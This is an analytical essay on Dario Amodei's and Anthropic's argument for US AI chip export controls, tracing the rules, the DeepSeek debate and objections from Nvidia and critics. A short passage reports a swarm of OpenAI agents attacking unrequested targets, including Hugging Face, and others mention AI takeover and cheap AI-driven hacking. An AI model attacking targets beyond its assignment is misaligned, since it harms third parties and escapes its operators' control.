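# Dario Amodei and Anthropic's case for chip export controls before powerful AI arrives in 2026–27

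## The chips, the export rules and what Anthropic means by powerful AI

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the specialised chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. The rules have changed direction several times since then. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. He has argued since January 2025 that Washington should tighten the restrictions. He says AI more capable than almost any human could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and a country without enough chips then would not have it. Anthropic has made the same argument to the US government, and Nvidia has attacked that argument.

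In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) defined "powerful AI" by four properties in its reply to a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan. A powerful AI system matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. It can use all the interfaces available to a person doing digital work (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet). It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when needed, as a good employee would. It can also act on the physical world by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

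The definition comes with no test, so two people could disagree about whether the same model qualifies. Evaluators can measure how long a system works unaided, but the comparison with Nobel Prize winners is much harder to check, since the prizes reward discoveries and no examination measures the capacity to make one. Anthropic also uses Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which the word "country" matters for chip policy because it implies many copies of a model running at once. Anyone who has the trained model's file and enough chips can run those copies, so a developer needs chips both to train the model and to run it at that scale.

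### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many multiplications at once. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, using many thousands of linked chips for weeks or months.

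Running a finished model is called inference, or "sampling". The model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch weights from memory again for every token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Sampling has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, and training then strengthens whatever led to the good ones. A chip that is mediocre at ordinary training but quick at sampling can therefore still help a laboratory build a better model.

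"Compute" is the processing capacity available for both jobs, in practice the number and quality of a developer's chips. It matters because of what researchers call scaling laws. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Amodei trained language models of many sizes and found that their prediction error, or loss, fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. Given enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss L was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute spent on training. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Small reductions in loss have accompanied large gains in what models can do, and developers can use the curve to estimate in advance how far more compute will reduce the loss. The curve does not show how much compute a model will need to match a Nobel Prize winner.

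Washington can restrict the chip supply because so few companies are involved in it. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both American, design most of the leading chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all of those, mostly in Taiwan. It relies on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced kind. According to Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), 90 per cent of leading-edge semiconductors are made outside the United States. Washington can regulate those foreign factories through the "foreign direct product rule", which extends US export controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. It also presses the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt matching controls on chipmaking machines.

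### The rules from 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes these rules. Most of them require exporters to apply for a licence and set the standard officials use to review the application. A "presumption of denial" is effectively a ban, while "case-by-case review" leaves the decision to the administration in office.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the original controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia made the H800, essentially an H100 with slower links, and sold it to China lawfully.

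A second package, issued in October 2023, dealt with that. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes it as closing loopholes in the earlier rule. It took effect on 17 November. BIS dropped the link-speed test and relied chiefly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 and the H800 both score about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*, the package also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, even for a site in another country.

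Nvidia redesigned its chip again and brought out the H20 for China in 2024. The H20 scores under 2,400, but its memory is faster than the H100's. Anthropic singled the chip out in March 2025 because this memory makes it excel at sampling, and so at the reinforcement learning behind the newest models, even though it is weaker than the H100 for initial training.

By then the Biden administration had issued its last and most ambitious export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department issued it on 15 January 2025, and according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Earlier rules had concentrated on China and a limited group of other countries, but this one divided the whole world into three tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 faced few restrictions, and adversaries in Tier 3 faced strict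 controls. Most other countries fell into Tier 2, where each was limited to roughly 50,000 H100s, or their equivalent, through 2027. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced models.

A buyer in a Tier 2 country could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and the chips did not count against the national cap. The exemption for small orders spared universities and ordinary businesses much paperwork, but somebody buying on China's behalf could place several orders just below the threshold. Anthropic asked the government to lower the threshold.

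The Diffusion Rule never came into full use. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Industry and allied governments had protested against it. The rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months, but nobody enforced its new requirements. This caused enough confusion that on 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' overseas sites was still in force. The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026.

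### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted direct sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring an export licence. About three months later it told Nvidia that shipments could resume. Becher recounts this reversal in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

President Trump went further in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell China the H200. This chip is as fast at arithmetic as the H100 but has more and faster memory, and its TPP is more than six times the H20's. The government would take a 25 per cent cut. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips travelled through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect the money as a tariff.

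The legal terms followed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits, as does the H100, which the 2022 rule had kept out of China. The limits exclude Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper (the family that includes the H100, H20 and H200).

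To meet the conditions, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users. A company's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half its shipments of that product to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Exports to Chinese companies' sites outside China still face a presumption of denial.

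### The position in December 2026

For most of the year, Beijing was the larger obstacle to H200 sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August the Chinese government let the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number, deciding each import separately. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. That condition was hard to reconcile with the American rule, under which exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, still faced a presumption of denial.

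Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on a 17 November call. At about $23,500 each, the price implied by Anthropic's figure of $40 million for 1,700 H100s, that would be at most about 100,000 chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Kress also said on the call that the company's forecasts no longer included any such sales. The H200 and weaker chips can still be licensed for export and Blackwell chips remain off limits, but Nvidia has stopped shipping Hopper chips to China.

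Chinese companies can also rent chips located in other countries, which a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to restrict. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 760 H200s, less than half of the Diffusion Rule's exemption for a single buyer. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies there, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. The separate export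 controls that the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic's own models in June 2026 concerned access to finished models, not the sale of chips.

All of these rules are regulations, which an administration can rewrite on its own, as the H20 and H200 decisions showed. Several bills in Congress would put limits into statute. They began moving faster in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He had returned to the job by 3 December, when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee.

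The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blackwell sales are already prohibited, so the ban would mainly stop the president from allowing them. The review period could matter more in practice, because it would let Congress block any new H200 licence.

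The Chip Security Act is meant to help officials tell whether a buyer has diverted exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on these chips. The mechanism could be software that checks a chip's location or just a periodic audit of the data centre. Rehman objects that predictable inspections give an offender the chance to move the evidence. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would give the Commerce Department statutory power over rented computing, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026).

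Supporters want the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts included in the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December. It was the first time he had done so, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last the sponsors needed. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the defence bill's text, and none of these measures was law.

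## Amodei and Anthropic's argument, premise by premise

Amodei first proposed denying chips to rivals in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay that is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and government. He recommended an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. To get that lead, the coalition would secure its own supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It could then use military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive. The physicist Max Tegmark, who attacks the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, says the think tank RAND used the same name for it.

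On 6 January 2025, two weeks before President Trump's second inauguration, *The Wall Street Journal* published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, an opinion article by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and that it would finish tasks that take people months or years, such as designing weapons or curing diseases. They also argued that Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best, were much less capable than Nvidia's, and that China might be unable to make enough of them.

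### The DeepSeek essay

Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek put the cost of training the model underneath it, V3, at about $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. If a Chinese company could do this so cheaply, perhaps the controls had failed, or perhaps chips no longer mattered much. Amodei answered both suggestions within days, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. His argument has six premises:

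1. When training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on smarter models and do not buy fewer chips. (An observation, which he projects forward.)
2. AI that outdoes nearly everyone at nearly every task will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. (A forecast.)
3. Companies will most likely build it in 2026–27. (A forecast.)
4. Several American companies will have the chips by then, and China's own chips will not be able to compete. (A forecast.)
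5. Only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips. (A causal claim, which includes a forecast about smuggling.)
6. AI systems can help to make smarter AI systems, so a temporary lead may become a durable one. (A forecast, which Amodei offers only as a possibility.)

Amodei concluded that the controls would do more than anything else to decide whether the world became "bipolar" or "unipolar". In a bipolar world, both the United States and China have powerful AI. He did not expect that balance to last, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. In a unipolar world, only the United States and its allies have powerful AI, at least for a time, and they might turn that into a lasting lead.

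The observation about spending has the best evidence. In Amodei's illustration, which uses invented numbers, a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40 per cent of important coding tasks, and a $100 million run produces one that solves 60 per cent. If engineers find a "compute multiplier" of 2, an improvement that halves the cost of any given result, a company can match the 40 per cent model for $5 million. If it still spends $10 million, it gets what $20 million used to buy, a model that solves about 46 per cent on the same curve. Companies had raised their budgets because better models are worth so much more.

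An efficiency gain that both sides have therefore does not help the side with fewer chips catch up. If each side's effective compute is its number of chips times its efficiency multiplier, a shared multiplier leaves the ratio between them unchanged. China would close the gap only by finding improvements that American companies lacked, and Amodei expected American companies to adopt any new improvements DeepSeek had made.

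The figure of "millions of chips" is weaker. Amodei did not derive it, and it does not follow from scaling laws alone. He also did not specify which chips he meant. According to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (April 2025), about a million H20s went to China in 2024, and Chinese companies then ordered 1.3 million more. China had therefore legally obtained its first million chips before Amodei wrote. But a million H20s have at most the arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s, so the argument works only if he meant millions of chips of roughly the H100's class.

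Amodei expected some smuggling. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and he thought any H100s among them must have been smuggled. He argued that a $1 billion trade can be hidden, but a $10 billion or $100 billion trade is much harder to hide. At the same price, about $20,000 a chip, a million chips would cost $20 billion. He also saw DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, because without them it would probably have had only H100s.

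### DeepSeek's costs and the trend

DeepSeek's low costs would have damaged the argument if they had shown a way around the need for chips. To test this, Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained seven to ten months earlier. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of quality falls about fourfold a year, so after a year a model as good as Sonnet should cost a quarter as much. But V3 was weaker than Sonnet, and he estimated that its quality would have cost half as much as Sonnet's even when Sonnet was trained. Combining the two factors, DeepSeek could have spent an eighth of Sonnet's training cost and still have been on trend.

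Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Sonnet. DeepSeek's $6 million was a fifth of that if the figure was $30 million, and about an eighth if it was $50 million. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on trend "at best and probably not even that".

The conclusion depends heavily on Amodei's guess that costs fall fourfold a year. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of about 1.68 a year, and he supposed that the pace had since risen and that better hardware added to it. At 1.68, the expected saving is only about 3.4 times, even after doubling for V3's weakness, and DeepSeek beat the trend comfortably. Amodei was also generous in allowing a full year of falling costs. Over seven to ten months, a fourfold annual fall gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or roughly 4.5 to 6.3 after the same doubling. On those figures, DeepSeek is still about on trend if Sonnet cost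 $30 million, but ahead if it cost $50 million. Amodei declined to give the exact cost, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek was on trend or ahead of it.

Even if DeepSeek had been somewhat ahead of the trend, the case for controls would still have held. The $6 million covered one training run but not the research behind it. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's total stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, so its success did not show that a company could succeed with very few chips.

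Amodei explained R1 separately. DeepSeek had made it by adding a stage of reinforcement learning to V3. Every company was then spending so little on this stage that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could build good reasoning models at once. He expected spending on the stage to rise to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, after which the companies with the most chips would pull ahead.

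### Why the date matters

Export controls also give China a reason to develop its own chips. Amodei accepted this in a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider for the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, and agreed that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. He called that timescale "almost irrelevant", because he expected the critical period to be 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI arrived in 2040 instead, the controls might by then have helped create a strong competitor to Nvidia.

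Anthropic made the timing argument most strongly in its April 2025 comment. "The strategic window for export controls is now—not later," it wrote, and the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". American chips were then far better than Chinese ones, so controls would have the most effect if imposed immediately. That effect would then grow for a few years, because the rule fixed a performance limit while American chips kept improving. Anthropic cited an estimate that by 2027 countries confined to older chips could face training costs ten times as high.

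The claim of a "decisive" advantage is much bolder than Amodei's in January, when he wrote only that a lead might become durable. Anthropic gave no argument for it in the comment. A year later, the company had moved away from the idea. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's paper on competition with China, warns against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won.

Anthropic and Amodei have also been more confident about the date in some places than in others. The table includes the web page where Anthropic summarised its March 2025 submission to the White House.

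| Document | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Pottinger | January 2025 | "By 2027", AI "will likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners" |
| Amodei, essay on DeepSeek | January 2025 | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" |
| Anthropic, submission to the White House | March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| Anthropic, web summary of that submission | March 2025 | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
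| Anthropic, Diffusion Rule comment | April 2025 | "may emerge by 2027"; "could be only 18-36 months away" |
| Anthropic, *2028* | May 2026 | 2028, "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived" |

The submission gives late 2026 as the earliest plausible date for powerful AI. The web page gives it as the start of a short period in which Anthropic expects powerful AI, and narrows "2027" to "early 2027". The page also attributes this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The April comment's 18 to 36 months run from October 2026 to April 2028, past the end of the period in the DeepSeek essay.

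These differences affect the policy. If powerful AI is merely possible by 2026–27, that supports export controls as a kind of insurance, to be weighed against their drawbacks if it takes longer to arrive. Anthropic's claim that the window is now requires that date to be likely.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic made four requests about chips in its March 2025 submission, and in April it repeated three of them and added a fifth:

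- **Control the H20.** The government did this in April, before Anthropic sent its comment, and Anthropic applauded.
- **Require agreements between governments.** A country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. It would align its export controls with Washington's, act against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. In April Anthropic added measures against remote use by China.
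- **Lower the threshold of 1,700 H100s** for orders without a licence. Anthropic proposed no number and left the choice to the government's End-User Review Committee.
- **Give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money** for enforcement.
- **Keep the Diffusion Rule in force while revising it,** with no change to the compliance dates. Anthropic argued that any pause would invite stockpiling, and pointed to the $16 billion of H20 orders that Chinese companies had placed before the April restriction.

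The administration announced that it would rescind the rule two weeks after Anthropic sent the comment, and it let H20 sales resume that summer.

Anthropic also asked for help with security at the laboratories. A thief who copied a trained model's file would get the benefit of the chips used to train it without buying any. In its March submission, Anthropic warned that a single successful theft could significantly harm the whole system of export controls.

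### Room for caution

Amodei had warned for years about the dangers of a race to build AI, and in a ChinaTalk interview Schneider asked how he reconciled that with trying to keep China behind. He replied that the controls were a way to escape the race. If the two countries were level, he argued, neither could stop to make its systems safe without falling behind. Opponents of American safety laws had said that any delay would let China jump ahead, and he called this "absolutely correct". But with a two-year lead, American companies could perhaps spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead.

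A country can widen its lead by going faster or by holding its rival back. Amodei favoured export controls, which hold the rival back, because going faster leaves less time for caution. He thought a lead of more than two years was not feasible, and admitted that the whole plan might prove futile.

This argument requires less of a lead than the DeepSeek essay's does. The lead need not be permanent or decisive, only long enough to allow a pause. But American companies also compete with one another, and being ahead of China does not make any of them stop for six months. Amodei answered that a law can bind all American companies at once, whereas nothing comparable can bind the United States and China. Congress had passed no such law. He thought Washington should still try to cooperate with Beijing, though he expected little from it without compelling evidence that AI threatened both countries.

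Amodei also did not want to keep China from the benefits of AI. He suggested that American companies could rent China access to their models for work such as drug development or energy production, while blocking military uses. Anthropic itself does not offer such access. Its representative, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate hearing in December 2025 that the company barred users in China and majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

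### The argument in 2026

Chhabra also told the senators that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Later that month, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He repeated the comparison in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on the risks of AI published on 26 January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

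In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei used the weapons comparison against the view that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. He wrote that selling the chips on that theory was like selling missiles and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He also repeated that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period would probably fall within those years. The comparison depends on that forecast, because a chip resembles a weapon only if its buyer can turn it into powerful AI before the chip is obsolete.

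By May 2026, Anthropic was measuring the lead in months. *2028* describes two scenarios. In the first, Washington closes the remaining loopholes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, so China gets equivalent models in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington leaves them open and Chinese models are only a few months behind, which Anthropic calls "neck-and-neck". Anthropic estimated that American models were already "at least several months ahead", which is much closer to the second scenario than the first, so Washington still had to create the 12-to-24-month lead.

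The paper also argues that a shortage of chips could keep a country behind, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. The side with more chips therefore finds more improvements. As AI models take over more of that research, the side with better models and more chips to run them on should improve faster still. Anthropic asked for action against smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad and the sale of chipmaking equipment. It also wanted the government to deter Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

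In June, Amodei wrote that measures such as export controls were "not enough" (Amodei). In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking his own industry to slow down. He was persuaded by the much faster improvement of AI, which came from using AI to build it, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, having democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

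In the essay, Amodei still wants Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines out of China's hands, and to act against smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In February 2025 he had told ChinaTalk that remote access was a less immediate concern, because an American provider can cut it off at once.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) paraphrases Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability, but a lead of several months is too short for that. On his reasoning, the United States must first widen its lead, which is the purpose of the controls, or persuade China to slow down too.

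In November, Amodei again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He also proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. In January 2025, he had thought this process might turn a temporary American lead into a durable one. If American companies accept the limits, their lead will grow more slowly, and keeping it will depend even more on China's shortage of chips.

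## The case against, from Nvidia, Beijing and other critics

Jensen Huang agrees with Amodei that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, that America "must win the global AI competition". But he thinks selling chips to China helps the United States do so.

### Huawei and the American "tech stack"

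Two of the three principles in Huang's statement concern chips: the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, and American customers should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. He sees no conflict between these principles and selling to China. Two days before the statement, he told House members that banning all sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 he complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95 per cent to zero, and said he could not imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea.

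Huang argued the point at greatest length in April 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where the host, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed him hard. Huang said China already makes plenty of chips, and he rated those made on an older 7-nanometre process as roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Weaker chips use more electricity for the same work, but China has electricity to spare and can run more of them. In his view, a ban therefore denies China little and drives Chinese programmers to Huawei.

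Huang said half of the world's AI developers are in China. Software tuned to one company's chips runs worse on another's, and moving it takes a lot of work, so developers tend to keep using the same company's chips. If Chinese companies tune their models to Huawei's chips and give the models away, customers in the Middle East and the global south will have a reason to buy Huawei's chips too. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first. Supporters of chip sales to China also say the revenue pays for research in the United States.

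The Trump administration's reasons were partly the same. When it let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. When Trump announced the H200 decision that December, he said it would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. The decision followed his October summit with Xi Jinping, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

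Anthropic answered the "addiction" theory in September 2025 through Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said China's usual practice is to "buy it until you can make it", then expel the American supplier and compete with it abroad. He challenged Schneider, the host, to name an industry where dependence had lasted. Schneider pointed out that Anthropic trained models on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google on its own TPUs, so companies could evidently leave Nvidia. Chhabra replied that if a company could do it, a determined state probably could too.

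Anthropic has the better argument on dependence. Beijing held back H200 imports for much of 2026, so Chinese developers' preferences may not decide whether China depends on American chips. The revenue argument is also weak at the present scale. Nvidia's licensed Chinese sales in its third quarter were $2.4 billion, about 4 per cent of the $60 billion a quarter that Patel mentioned in the interview, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*. Huang would say that the sales could be far larger, since he values the Chinese market at $50 billion.

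Huang also had trouble explaining why China wants chips that it supposedly does not need. He told Patel that these were chips the Chinese "can make themselves", but then said that they bought Nvidia's because "our chips are better". Both statements can be true if China already has enough compute for anything dangerous, and Huang said it had passed that threshold. Patel denied that there was such a threshold. He argued that any extra compute helps, and that a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand. Nvidia's own growth supports Patel's argument, because its customers keep finding uses for more compute.

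Anthropic's reply is weaker on Huawei. A Chinese company that buys from Nvidia might otherwise have bought from Huawei, and Huawei would have gained the money and the experience of supporting a large customer. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's chips add to China's total. Chhabra saw "next to no likelihood" of stopping Chinese chipmaking, and said the question was what to do in the meantime.

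### If powerful AI comes later

Patel told Huang that there were a few critical years in which China could not make enough chips. Huang asked, "What is the critical year you're talking about?" Patel meant the next few. Huang replied that the world's models had better be built on American technology during those years, which did not answer Patel's worry about what the models could do. But the date is a weakness in the case for controls, and some researchers doubt that AI will change the world so soon.

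In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform economies over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also criticise "nonproliferation" policies, including export controls on hardware, as hard to enforce and likely to concentrate power. If they are right about the timescale, and China catches up in chips within 10 to 15 years, as Amodei thinks it probably will, the controls could lose their effect before most of the benefits of AI arrive.

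The table illustrates the problem using two possible dates. Its four numbers are invented, and each gives China's compute for every 100 units the United States has.

| | Powerful AI arrives in 2027 | Powerful AI arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| With export controls | 15 | 90 |
| Without export controls | 50 | 70 |

In 2027 the controls would have cut China's compute by 70 per cent, just when it matters. But by 2040 Huawei and its suppliers would have grown faster because they had many years without Nvidia as a competitor. China would then have more compute than if Nvidia had kept selling there, and Washington would be unable to cut off the supply.

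On these numbers the controls gain 35 units in the early case and lose 20 in the late one. If a unit is worth the same at either date, they produce an expected net gain only if the chance of early arrival exceeds 20/55 (about 36 per cent). Chhabra, who expected "transformative capabilities" within three years, spoke of a probability of 60 or 70 per cent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, gave powerful AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

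Yet Mowshowitz can consistently support export controls, because powerful AI could arrive at any time between the two dates. If each row of the table changes steadily from 2027 to 2040, their values cross in about 2035, and the controls help if powerful AI arrives before then. Amodei has also moved to a longer window. In September 2026 he wrote that AI would matter most geopolitically over the "next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). That window ends by late 2031, more than three years before the earliest date his estimate implies for China catching up.

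The 2040 column depends on the assumption that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Chhabra disputes this, dating China's drive for self-sufficiency to the first Trump administration's actions against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, before the 2022 controls. But chipmakers need customers as well as a motive, and Huawei still gains customers when Nvidia is absent from the market.

The objection is weaker against controls on chipmaking equipment, because these make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to expand. In ChinaTalk's notes on the Huang interview, Schneider calls China's reliance on foreign tools Washington's most important lever and complains that the administration has made almost no progress on it.

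Anthropic has a partial answer to the claim that AI will spread slowly. Chhabra separates the race to build the best models from the races to sell AI abroad and to adopt it at home, and argues that chips matter in all three. A chip shortage would thus slow China's use of AI as well as its research. This makes the controls more useful to Washington, but it is in tension with Amodei's statement that he did not want to deny China the medical and economic benefits of AI. His main argument depends on powerful AI arriving by about the early or middle 2030s, and if it takes until 2040, Anthropic has little argument for banning chip sales now.

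### Objections to the race itself

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues. He thinks democracies need enough AI to deter attack and defend themselves. But in a September 2026 essay, he argues that Amodei skips most of the steps between having a better model and dominating another country.

One country could have the best model while another has more robots, better factories and wider adoption. Drones need minerals, components, assembly lines and trained military units, which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide. Bauschard asks whether an advantage works outside the laboratory, can defeat the other side's countermeasures and will outlast the next model release. A gap would matter, he says, if, for example, China could launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that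 American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

Schneider, who favours controls, also doubts that an advantage in hacking would last. Defenders can disconnect important networks from the internet, and armies still need large quantities of ordinary weapons. Mowshowitz, by contrast, considers it obvious that Amodei's "country of geniuses" could take over the world, and that anyone who controlled it could do the same. He also expects such systems to improve themselves rapidly, which would soon make comparisons of today's factories and armies out of date.

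Amodei's essay mentions AI-driven drones as a way for China to dominate democracies, but does not explain the role of the factories needed to build them. Chhabra has been more specific about hacking. He said that an Anthropic demonstration put the cost of repeating the breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, at well under 50 cents of model output, and that attempting it worldwide would probably cost less than $10,000. He also admitted worrying about whether American industry could make use of the new capabilities. The Equifax figures are evidence that AI makes attacks cheap, which is a good reason to want better defences before an adversary has the same models, but they do not show that the side with the better model wins a war.

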